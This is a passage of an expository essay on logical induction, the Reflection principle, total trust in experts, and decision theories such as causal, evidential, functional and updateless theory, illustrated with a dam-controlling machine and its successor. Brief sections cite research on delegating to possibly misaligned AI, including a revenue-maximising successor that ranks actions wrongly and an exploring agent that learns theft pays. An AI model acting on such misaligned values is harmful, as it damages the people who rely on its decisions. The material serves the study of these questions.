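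Such an estimator may not exist, even though no obstacle is known. The 2024 paper treats it as a hypothetical algorithm and notes that checking whether a given estimator satisfies the two laws can be hard. The paper also considers a condition that is easier to check, that the errors average zero over a specified collection of expressions, and finds barriers to meeting it in two estimation problems. Logical inductors provably exist, but they do not offer the guarantees by a set deadline that a heuristic estimator would offer if anyone could build one.

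## When to adopt another reasoner's opinion

A logical inductor learns to price a claim today at the price it expects later. Bas van Fraassen had proposed a stricter rule for rational people in *Belief and the Will* (1984). Philosophers call it Reflection, and it concerns a person's present probability for A on the supposition that her later probability for A will be r:

*P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r*

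The machine at the dam obeys this rule in the barometer example. It gives a storm a probability of 0.2, and it knows that this will rise to about 0.69 if the barometer falls and drop to about 0.03 if it does not. Its later probability will be 0.69 only if the barometer falls, and the probability it now gives a storm, conditional on the barometer falling, is already 0.69. The same reasoning works for any agent that is certain it will learn only truths and update on them by Bayes' rule.

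Van Fraassen meant the rule to apply more widely. He held that stating a probability is more like making a commitment than describing one's state of mind, so someone who doubts her own future opinions is like someone who makes a promise and adds that she may not keep it. According to *Reflections on reflection* (1994), he supported this "counterintuitive principle" with a Dutch book argument in which the bets are made at different times.

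Suppose the dam's night operator knows that long shifts make her overconfident about storms. She now gives a storm a probability of only 0.7, conditional on her own probability for it being 0.9 at dawn. A bookmaker buys a ticket from her for 70 cents that pays a dollar if there is a storm, and they agree to cancel the sale unless her probability at dawn is 0.9. If it is, he sells the ticket back to her for 90 cents, and she loses 20 cents whether or not there is a storm. With a small side bet on whether her probability will be 0.9 at dawn, he can ensure that she loses money even if it isn't.

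### Forgetting, drugs and bias

The operator's opinion about herself seems reasonable, though, and critics of Reflection soon found clearer cases. William Talbott (1991) considered a man who is certain that he is eating spaghetti for dinner. A year later he will have forgotten the meal and will know only that he eats spaghetti, say, one night in ten. Reflection would require him to be only about 10% confident now that he is eating spaghetti. In the same year, David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone about to take it should not conclude that if she is confident tomorrow that she can fly, she probably can.

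van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens. He put forward a more general principle, by which a person's present probability must lie within the range of those she thinks she may come to have. The spaghetti case is a difficulty for this version too, because the diner's present certainty lies outside the range if he is sure that he will forget.

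Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes the original principle as being about learning, or favourable changes of opinion in general. This sets the awkward cases aside, but leaves open what to do about a change that one expects to be partly unfavourable. R. A. Briggs gave an answer in *Distorted Reflection* (2009). A person who is certain that she will update correctly on true evidence should obey Reflection as it stands. Anyone else should apply a correction:

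*P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r − D*

Here D is how much she expects her later probability to exceed the one she would reach by updating her present beliefs on whatever she learns in the meantime. The operator expects an excess of 0.2, so she should give a storm a probability of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, as she does. For the diner, D is about −0.9, so he should remain certain, since 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Briggs argues that the bookmaker's profit from the operator reveals her self-doubt rather than an inconsistency in her beliefs. The formula doesn't determine D, so she has to supply it from her present opinion of her later self.

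### Experts who are unsure of themselves

The same rule can apply to someone else if we replace P_later with an expert's probabilities, which the trustor adopts on learning what they are. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) use "expert" broadly, to include better-informed people, objective chances and what one's own evidence supports. They show that the rule fails when an expert is "modest", meaning unsure of her own probabilities.

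Modesty is common. A human forecaster may be unsure how much confidence her evidence justifies. A coherent machine that can reason about its own probabilities cannot know all of them exactly, because of the probabilistic liar paradox.

Suppose the river tonight will be low, middling or high, and the machine gives each level a probability of one third. The successor has more gauges, so its probabilities depend on the true level. The numbers are from an example by Dorst and colleagues, here in sixteenths:

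| True level | Successor's probability for low | for middling | for high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| Middling | 5/16 | 8/16 | 3/16 |
| High | 4/16 | 4/16 | 8/16 |

The successor is unsure which row of this table describes it. If it knew its own probabilities exactly, it could look them up and read off the level.

Suppose the machine learns that the successor's probabilities are those of the top row. The successor has these probabilities only when the river is low, so the machine's probability for "low" becomes (1/3) / (1/3) = 1. But Reflection requires the machine to adopt the successor's probability, 1/2. It cannot do both, and the same happens with the other rows. The conflict arises with any modest expert, whatever the numbers, because a modest expert gives a probability below 1 to the claim "these are the expert's probabilities", and anyone who supposes that claim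 true must give it a probability of 1.

Adam Elga (2013) located the trouble in a difference of information. By learning the successor's probabilities, the machine has learned something that the successor itself doesn't know. It should therefore adopt the probabilities that the successor would have if it learned this too. Ned Hall and David Lewis had made the same repair to a principle about objective chance in 1994. In symbols, with π for the trustor's probabilities, P for the expert's, whatever they are, and ρ for a particular set of probabilities:

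*π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ)*

In the example, a successor in the top row gives "low" a probability of 8/16. If it learned that it was in the top row, its probability for "low" would become (8/16) / (8/16) = 1, which matches the machine's.

Dorst and colleagues accept that a trustor should obey Elga's principle but show that obeying it is not enough. They describe a reasoner that gives a probability of only 0.2 to whichever of two possibilities is true. Suppose a program like this forecasts storms, and the machine starts with even odds. Anyone who learned that the program gave a storm 0.2 would know that a storm was coming, and so would the program if it learned this about itself. The machine and the corrected program therefore agree, which satisfies Elga's principle. But if the program had to bet a dollar on whether there will be a storm, it would choose the wrong side every time, because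 it would bet using its uncorrected probabilities and the principle concerns only the corrected ones.

### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition on the expert's actual estimates. Let X be any quantity whose value depends on which possibility is true, such as tomorrow's flood damage. Write E_π(X) for the trustor's expectation of X and E(X) for the expert's. The trustor totally trusts the expert if, for every quantity X and every threshold t that the expert's estimate might reach:

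*E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t*

If the trustor learns that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, the trustor's own estimate of X is also at least t. Applying the condition to −X gives the corresponding rule for estimates of at most t. Neither rule requires the trustor to adopt the expert's exact estimate, so there is no longer a contradiction when the expert does not know her own exact probabilities.

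Suppose that with the gates shut, a high river does 24 units of damage and a lower river does none. The successor's estimate of the damage is 4/16 × 24 = 6 when the river is low, 3/16 × 24 = 4.5 when it is middling, and 12 when it is high. The machine's estimates pass at each threshold:

- If the successor's estimate is at least 12, the river must be high, and the machine expects damage of 24.
- If it is at least 6, the river is low or high with equal probability, and the machine expects 12.
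- If it is at least 4.5, the machine has learned nothing, and it expects 8.

### Handing over every decision

Dorst and colleagues prove that a trustor totally trusts an expert if and only if, in every decision problem, she expects the expert's choice to be at least as good for her as any option she could pick herself. They assume that the expert chooses according to the trustor's utilities and that there are finitely many possibilities.

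With two options the proof is short. Let X be the gain from taking one option instead of the other. The expert takes it when E(X) is positive. By total trust, the trustor then also expects X to be positive, so she agrees with the choice. When E(X) is negative, she expects X to be negative and agrees again. Letting the expert decide is therefore at least as good as always taking the option or always refusing it. (If E(X) is zero, total trust makes the expert's choice acceptable by a slightly longer argument.)

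Conversely, suppose total trust fails. Then for some X and t, the trustor expects X to be worth less than t, given that the expert's estimate is at least t. Suppose the expert can choose between X and a fixed sum slightly below t. The expert takes X exactly when its estimate is at least t, and in those cases the trustor would prefer the fixed sum.

The machine can check this preference in the case of the gates. Opening them wastes 10 units of water whatever the river's level. If the machine decides alone, it keeps them shut, with an expected loss of 24/3 = 8. The successor opens them only when its estimate of the damage exceeds 10, which happens only when the river is high. Its expected loss is 10/3, so the machine should let the successor decide.

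A harder decision is whether to send a repair crew into the spillway. Sending the crew gains 5 units if the river is low but loses 1 if it is middling and 10 if it is high. The machine expects sending the crew to lose 2 units, so it would not send them. The successor estimates the gain from sending them as −0.25, −0.81 and −4 at the three levels, so it never sends them either, and the machine loses nothing by letting the successor decide.

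But if the successor's middle row were 6/16, 8/16, 2/16, a shift of one sixteenth from "high" to "low", its estimate for the crew at a middling level would be (6 × 5 − 8 × 1 − 2 × 10) / 16 = 0.125. It would send the crew exactly when the river was middling, losing 1 unit each time, so the machine would do better to decide for itself. The successor would still choose correctly about the gates.

Nobody can check every possible decision, but Dorst and colleagues give an equivalent test with finitely many steps. Each row of the table must be a weighted average, with no negative weights, of the other rows and the opinion the expert would have if she learned which row she was in. The trustor's own probabilities must also be such an average of the rows. In the original table, the middle row is 7/12 of the top row, plus 1/12 of the bottom row, plus 1/3 of certainty that the river is middling. The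 other two rows also pass. The machine's even odds are 1/4 of the top row, 1/3 of the middle and 5/12 of the bottom, so the machine totally trusts this successor. For the altered middle row, the weight on the bottom row would have to be −1/6, so no trustor could totally trust that successor, whatever her own probabilities.

A reasoner also totally trusts an expert exactly when she expects the expert's estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as her own, on every measure of accuracy by which a reasoner always expects her own estimate to score best. Expecting the expert to be more accurate on squared error, a popular measure, is not enough for total trust. Dorst and colleagues describe a reasoner who expects the expert to have a smaller squared error than her on every claim, but becomes only 80% confident of a certain claim on learning that the expert is at least 90% confident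 of it.

Few experts deserve trust on every question. *Local Trust* considers a forecaster whom one trusts only about rain. On learning that she is 75% confident of rain, one becomes 70% confident, yet one would still rather let her decide any bet on rain than bet on one's own initial opinion. She may know her own probabilities, so Reflection differs from total trust even for immodest experts when the trust covers only one question. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that the decision theorem also holds question by question, but they have proved only that preferring the expert's choices implies total trust.

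### The value of free information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who can get free information before choosing should expect to do at least as well by getting it as by choosing immediately. Whatever the agent learns, it can still take the option it would have taken without the information, so picking the best option for each possible result cannot lower its expected utility. The agent expects to do strictly better if some result would lead it to a better option.

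In the barometer example, the machine's expected loss without a reading was 8. If it looks first, it opens the gate when the barometer falls, which adds 0.26 × 10 = 2.6 to the expected loss. Otherwise it keeps the gate shut and risks a loss of 40 with probability 0.02, which adds 0.8. The total is 3.4, so the reading is worth 4.6 units. The theorem assumes that the agent will update correctly and that looking at the barometer doesn't affect the river.

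We can treat the machine that has seen the barometer as an expert and the machine that has not as the trustor. By Good's theorem, the trustor should let the expert choose. This expert knows what it has learned, so it knows its own probabilities. Earlier work by Brian Skyrms and Simon Huttegger showed that, for such experts, preferring their choice in every decision is equivalent to Reflection. Total trust extends the result to modest experts, for whom Reflection fails.

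Good's theorem also implies that learning an expert's opinion before deciding is at least as good as letting her decide. If the successor reports its probabilities before anyone decides about the repair crew, the machine can work out the river's level from the table and send the crew only when the river is low. That is worth 5/3 units on average, whereas the successor would never send the crew if it decided alone. Total trust compares the expert only with the trustor's uninformed judgement. This is the relevant comparison when the successor must act too fast to be consulted or has too many probabilities to report.

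### What logical inductors have and lack

A logical inductor's self-trust has the same one-sided form. Its present probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability being clearly above 0.95, is at least 0.95, apart from an error that shrinks over time. The inductor, too, can rely on a reasoner that knows its own probabilities only approximately.

Total trust uses sharp thresholds, so it fails for self-referential claims that the inductors' gradual threshold can handle. An example is "the expert's probability for this claim is below one half". A trustor who learns that the probability is at least one half knows that the claim is false, and a trustor who is certain that the probability is below one half is certain that the claim is true.

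The inductors' theorem on self-trust concerns single sentences, and Dorst and colleagues show that trusting an expert's probabilities on single claims, threshold by threshold, does not guarantee good decisions. In their counterexample, the trustor gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The expert's probabilities are (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) if the first possibility is true, (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) if the second is and (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) if the third is. For every claim about which possibility is true, if the trustor learns that the expert's probability is at least t, the trustor's own probability is then at least t too. Suppose a bet pays 29 in the first possibility, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert values the bet at 6.9, 0.3 and 0.6 in the three possibilities and so always accepts it, but the trustor expects to lose 0.26 by it.

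A companion theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, about quantities multiplied by weights that depend on later prices, narrows this gap by yielding a similar inequality for the later estimate of any bounded quantity that a program can describe efficiently. But it too holds only in the limit. Total trust guarantees that handing over a decision today does not increase expected loss, whatever the stakes. But an inductor's estimate today may still contain an error, and the effect of that error on expected loss grows with the stakes. If a flood would cause a loss of 1,000 units, an error of 0.01 in its probability changes the expected loss by 10 units, as much as the loss from opening the gates.

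### Where the trustor's probabilities come from

The theorem on total trust takes as given the trustor's probabilities for the possible situations and the probabilities that the expert would have in each of them. In the example, the machine believes the table. Whether the hand-over is a good choice under the theorem depends on these beliefs, even if they are inaccurate. *Local Trust* makes the same point about its forecaster, since only one's own reaction to her probabilities matters, not her actual record.

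Suppose a technician has crossed two cables, so that the successor has the bottom row's probabilities when the river is low and the top row's when it is high. The successor then opens the gates when the river is low, losing 10, and leaves them shut when it is high, losing 24. If the three levels are equally frequent, the average loss is 34/3, or about 11.3. The machine was coherent and satisfied total trust throughout, but it expected a loss of 3.3 and would have lost 8 by deciding for itself.

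The table also leaves out what the successor wants. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, extend the framework to AI systems whose values may differ from those of the person relying on them. They prove that if a person would let an AI make any decision from a sufficiently rich set, and the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, then it must share every strict preference between two actions that she would have after learning those beliefs and values. At the dam, a successor that maximises revenue fails this condition if it wrongly ranks even one pair of actions, such as releasing water before a storm and holding it for the evening's electricity prices. The proof doesn't cover modest systems, and Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks rarely behave like the expected-utility maximisers they assume.

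Handing over a limited class of decisions requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues compare how well the person and the AI would do on the problems each is likely to face, which may differ because the AI has options the person lacks. In one example, Alice has access to three boxes, whose average payoffs are 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also reach two boxes worth 2.5 and 5. If each of them faces one of their available boxes at random and opens it unless they expect to lose money, Alice averages about 0.67 and Bob 1.9. She should hand the decision over to him even if he charges a moderate fee.

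Their scoring rule for such comparisons can mislead, because it also penalises an agent for winning bets that it turns down. An AI that would earn 2 units but miss out on another 3 gets a worse score than a person who would earn 1 and miss nothing, even though she would be better off letting the AI decide. When both face the same problems, Herrmann and colleagues use a simpler rule that counts only mistakes, meaning losing bets accepted and winning bets turned down. This rule always ranks the two in the same order as their expected payoffs.

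Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study an intermediate option between relying fully on an AI and not relying on it at all. A designer decides which facts about a patient to reveal to an AI before it predicts whether the patient needs treatment. More information makes an aligned AI more useful and a misaligned one more harmful, so the best selection of facts depends on the designer's beliefs about the AI's reliability.

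A person can improve such beliefs by trial and error. Herrmann and colleagues describe someone who repeatedly chooses between deciding for herself and handing the decision over, and keeps track of the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm settled on the better policy. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. The engineers at the dam could let the successor handle hundreds of routine releases and still learn very little about how it would behave in a flood.

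## Choosing when the consequences have not been fully computed

When the machine compared deciding for itself with handing over the gates, it assumed it could work out what each option would lead to. Most decision theory makes the same assumption. Like AIXI, it treats an action as an input from outside the world, so there is a fact about what would follow from each action.

The machine, however, is a program inside the world it acts on. Its action follows from its code and its gauge readings, much as a digit of π follows from π's definition. If the machine knows its code and has time to work through it, it can prove "I will leave gate 3 shut". To find the expected utility of opening the gate, it must then divide the probability of "I open gate 3 and the town stays dry" by the probability of "I open gate 3". Both are zero, so the result is undefined.

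Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call a logically impossible supposition of this kind a counterpossible. They discuss attempts to formalise such suppositions with graphical models and with proof search. An agent that relies on proof search can choose wrongly even in a very simple problem.

### The $5 and $10 problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write this as two short programs. The universe U pays out whatever the agent A takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

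*If A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y.*

If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes $5, although one would expect it to find no such proof.

To see why, let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent's search would reach. The agent then takes $5.
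2. U is therefore 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because its "if" part is false.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

The conditional "If I take $10, I get nothing" is true because the agent does not take $10, and the agent does not take $10 because it has proved the conditional. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. In the same way, the machine at the dam could prove "If I open gate 3, the town floods" and then leave the gate shut, which makes the conditional true.

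One repair is to have the agent search for proofs about what it gets by taking each bill, starting with the shortest, and take the bill with the better proven outcome. In this universe it quickly proves that it gets whichever bill it takes, so it takes $10. But if we replace U with a program that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, that proof gets longer, and the agent may find the spurious proof first because it is still short.

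Another approach leaves the agent slightly uncertain about its own action, for example because its hardware might fail. The agent then never divides by zero, but its expectations can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Because it associates going right with being broken, it expects going right to end badly and keeps going left.

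It helps more if the agent takes each action now and then, at moments it cannot predict. A simple way to arrange this is to have the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. It then learns from experience what the $10 bill is worth. However, an action taken unpredictably can have different consequences from the same action taken as a regular practice. Suppose an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished as an anomaly, so the agent could learn from exploring that stealing is worthwhile, even though a settled policy of stealing would keep it from getting the job.

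### Newcomb's problem

The interviewer reacts to the agent's dispositions as well as its actions. Robert Nozick published the classic problem of this kind in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The boxes are already filled when the agent chooses. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

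Causal decision theory compares actions while holding fixed everything they do not cause. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever that box contains, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given the action. An agent that takes one box expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that takes both expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The evidential theorist therefore takes one box.

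Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a function that the agent computes. The agent picks the output that would have the best results, given that anything else computing the same function gets the same output. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has in effect computed the same function, so the agent takes one box. For the same reason, the agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, where the causal agents with reflective oracles defected.

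Evidential and functional decision theory differ when an action is evidence of something that does not depend on the agent's decision function. Suppose a gene makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under the simplest form of evidential decision theory, an agent should not smoke, because smoking is evidence of having the gene. Under functional decision theory, as under causal decision theory, the agent may smoke. Functional decision theory allows it because whether the agent has the gene does not depend on their decision function.

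The main philosophical objection to functional decision theory is that it can recommend an act that the agent knows will turn out worse than an alternative. William MacAskill gave an example in 2019. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right, and taking Right costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in Left if it expected the agent to take Right. The agent can see the bomb in Left. Functional decision theory still recommends taking Left, which would kill the agent, over paying $100 to take Right and live.

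Defenders reply that the predictor errs about such an agent only once in a trillion trillion times, and the example describes that one case. An agent disposed to take Left almost always finds no bomb and pays nothing, while one disposed to take Right pays $100 every time. The disposition to take Left therefore has the better expected result unless dying is as bad as losing about $10²⁶. This is a good argument for an engineer choosing which program to install before the predictor makes its prediction. It is much less persuasive for the agent looking at the bomb, whose choice is the subject of MacAskill's objection.

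Functional decision theory also has the difficulty with the $5 and $10 bills. The agent must consider what would follow if a function had an output that it does not have, and nobody has given a general account of how to do this.

### What reinforcement learners converge to

Engineers often train a program by trial and error instead of giving it a decision theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners that estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their environments, rewards also depend directly on the learner's policy, which is the probability it gives to each action. In their example, drivers who learn that self-driving cars are always careful cut in front of them more often.

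In their version of Newcomb's problem, the learner takes one box with probability p. The opaque box contains 10 units with probability p and is otherwise empty. The transparent box always contains 5. Taking one box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. The learner's average is therefore p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which is highest when it always takes one box. But at every value of p, taking both earns 5 more than taking one. The learner's estimates come to reflect this difference, so it moves towards p = 0 and ends up earning 5 instead of 10.

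Bell and colleagues prove that the learner's final policy is ratifiable if its estimates become accurate, it comes to choose almost only the best-looking actions, and its policy converges. A policy is ratifiable when every action it takes is optimal given that the learner follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that stops exploring early can get stuck on taking one box, since it may never find out that taking both earns more.

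A learner may never converge. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities and tries to avoid Death, who predicts its policy. Choosing each city with equal probability is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. A learner that takes the action that looks best, apart from occasional exploration, never gives the cities equal probability, so it cannot converge. Learners that shift their probabilities more gradually usually converged in simulations of a similar problem, but Bell and colleagues construct another problem in which such learners provably do not converge.

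These results depend on how the predictor works. If the predictor foresees the agent's actual choice with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, and the agent learns that taking one box earns more.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed a different approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). His agent regards the world as a program, or one of several possible programs, that calls the agent's decision procedure. When the agent receives an input, it considers every place where those programs call the procedure with that input, and picks the output with the best overall results. It does not first discard the possible worlds that the input rules out. Others later named this updateless decision theory, or UDT.

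Let π(o) be the action the agent takes on observing o, including anything it remembers. Let u be utility, and let E be the expectation under the agent's prior. Demski and colleagues state the original version, now called UDT 1.0, roughly as follows:

*π(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π(o) = a)*

An ordinary agent would update on the observation o before choosing a response. A UDT agent instead chooses the response to o that looks best from the prior. The definition refers to the agent's own policy π, which is possible because a program can contain a description of itself.

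Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, shows how updating on an observation can change an agent's choice. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this sees only a loss of $10 and refuses, whether it follows causal or evidential decision theory. A UDT agent evaluates policies from the prior, where paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 and refusing has a value of zero, so it pays.

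A game from Demski and Garrabrant has the same structure without the strange predictor. Alice gets a card that is high or low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and has an incentive to be honest. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss from 25 cents to nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she then loses a dollar. Her average loss is 50 cents if she always shows low cards and 25 cents if she never shows any card. A UDT agent keeps a low card hidden because it also considers how much a policy of showing low cards would lose when the card is high.

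Dai soon found cases in which UDT 1.0 fails to coordinate with itself. In one, an agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of this, tells it that this is the second round, and has it press again. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and anything else pays nothing. Suppose that in each round the agent assigns probability 0.8 to pressing red in the other. Pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so the agent presses red both times and gets $5.

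Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

*π = the policy ρ that maximises E(u | π = ρ)*

The agent has four possible policies in the button case. Pressing green in both rounds is worth $10, pressing red in both is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent presses green.

Comparing every policy in advance takes a lot of computation. A controller with only 50 possible gauge readings and two actions has 2⁵⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁵. Demski and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a powerful agent to settle everything in one such calculation, because real agents have to do new thinking when a situation arises.

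### A coin made of arithmetic

Omega could replace the coin with a distant digit of π, counting an even digit as heads and an odd one as tails. An agent that has not computed the digit gives each outcome a probability of one half, so the argument for paying seems unchanged. To act on that argument, the agent must decide using the beliefs it had before it computed the digit. Researchers call this logical updatelessness.

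A standard prior doesn't help, because a logically omniscient agent was never uncertain about the digit. A logical inductor can be uncertain about it, but its early prices can be almost anything. Paying looks worthwhile only if the probability of heads (here, an even digit) is below 10/11, or about 0.91. If the inductor's price for "the digit is even" were 0.95 on day 1, an agent that used the day 1 prices would refuse to pay for no good reason. At the dam, the same rule would make the machine choose its response to every flood using beliefs it held before it had thought about floods.

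Abram Demski suggested a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses it to choose a policy for using the conclusions of an inductor that runs for longer. Demski showed that this handles several problems that seem to need updateless reasoning, but he did not expect it to offer the kind of insight a real solution would.

Ideally, the agent would act on its later knowledge unless it had a specific reason not to. Demski and colleagues show how this works for ordinary evidence, which UDT uses in the same way that Omega does. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, then under UDT 1.1 the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead considers what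 the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay.

To apply updateless decision theory (UDT) to calculations, we have to specify what the agent observes. An agent that thinks for an hour may change many of its beliefs without receiving any new input, so Demski and colleagues treat its full list of beliefs as its observation. But on any given day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of the next day's probabilities is far longer than any of these sentences. The agent therefore has no probabilities for the observations that UDT needs to average over.

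In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed Bayesian logical induction to supply them. He leaves the inductor's prices for short sentences almost unchanged and adds prices for long sentences such as "tomorrow's price list will be Q". These must satisfy a balance condition for every sentence φ:

*today's price of φ = the average of its price in each possible list Q, weighted by today's probability of Q*

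For example, if φ's price is 0.4 today and will be either 0.7 or 0.2 tomorrow, the agent must assign a probability of 0.4 to the list with the higher price, since 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. Going from one day's prices to the next is then ordinary Bayesian updating on the new list, which can serve as UDT's observation. However, an agent that is certain tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's also meets the condition, and it would assign probability zero to every real change. Demski and colleagues conclude that further conditions are needed.

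In 2023, Martín Soto and Demski added conditions to logical induction to define a version of updateless decision theory. Demski and colleagues judge that version "not a very good one".

### Committing too early

Soto came to doubt that a fully satisfactory version exists. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he argues that an agent faces a trade-off whenever it decides whether a later action should depend on information it has yet to receive. If the action does depend on it, the agent can respond better to the facts, but other agents may be able to exploit that response.

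Suppose two dams release water into the same river, and each controller wants to release tonight, when electricity prices are high. If both do, the river floods. A controller that waits, and holds back if it sees the other release, avoids the flood. But a rival that foresees this will always release. The controller might therefore commit to releasing before it learns anything about the rival. If the rival will probably give way according to the controller's prior, committing looks best under that prior. When both controllers have such priors, both commit and the river floods.

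Yudkowsky objects in the discussion that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the earlier self must still decide which actions should depend on which information. No rule settles this for every prior, so agents with different priors can adopt policies that clash. He also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem, because it makes agents better at exploiting one another as well as at coordinating.

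Another contributor suggests updating on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent pays when Omega tosses a coin but refuses when Omega uses a digit the agent has computed, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replies that the line between the two kinds of information is not sharp, and that other agents may not give up the advantage of committing before they calculate. The contributor answers that Soto's bargaining cases seem to be arguments against logical updatelessness more than for it. The suggestion seems reasonable for the machine at the dam, which would lose money to a mugger who uses digits of π but would not be stuck with a flood policy from its first day.

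### Bounded inductive agents

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the question of what an untaken action would have led to. Their agent faces a series of decisions and learns only from the rewards it actually receives, which lie between 0 and 1. Many hypotheses compete to advise it. Each is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent chooses among them by auction:

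1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and takes the winning bid as its estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance. In round n, for example, hypothesis number i might get 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis's allowances add up to an unlimited sum over time, but the average paid out per round shrinks to zero.

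Suppose the $5 bill gives a reward of 0.3 and the $10 bill gives 0.6. One hypothesis recommends $10 and promises 0.6. Once it has saved 0.6 from its allowance, it can bid that amount, and it gets the money back whenever it wins. A hypothesis that recommends $5 and promises 0.9 loses 0.6 each time it wins with a bid of 0.9. It soon runs out of wealth, and its allowance then takes longer and longer to build up. A hypothesis that recommends $5 and accurately promises 0.3 is outbid. A false belief that the $10 bill is worthless cannot last, because the hypothesis that recommends $10 is eventually tested.

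The auction is one way to meet a more general standard, that of a bounded rational inductive agent, which has two conditions. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent estimates, the agent must test it, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

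Suppose that in every round t, some easily identified option yields a reward of at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and that Lₜ is easy to compute. The hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ never promises more than the option yields. It can therefore promise more than the agent's estimate only finitely many times, so the estimates are eventually at least Lₜ. Because the agent does not overestimate on average, its long-run average reward is at least the average of Lₜ.

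The guarantee covers a problem that no logically omniscient agent can solve consistently. One option pays ½, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew which option it would take should prefer the other. A bounded inductive agent learns to take the sure ½ almost every time. By the same theorem, it learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the digits of π are unpredictable to it, it also learns to bet on a distant binary digit only when the alternative pays less than ½.

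Oesterheld and colleagues reject a common standard for learners, that they should minimise regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the reward from the best option it could have taken. Minimising regret can lead to a lower reward. In one version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes earns ¼ with no regret, while always taking one box earns ¾ with a regret of ¼.

Their own standard has limits too. It concerns long-run averages, so it doesn't constrain what the machine does in its first flood. It also judges each choice by its immediate reward and generally agrees with evidential decision theory, under which an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. When two agents that meet the standard play a game, they can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. They can therefore learn to cooperate in the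 prisoner's dilemma, but they won't necessarily do so.

### Infra-Bayesian decision theory

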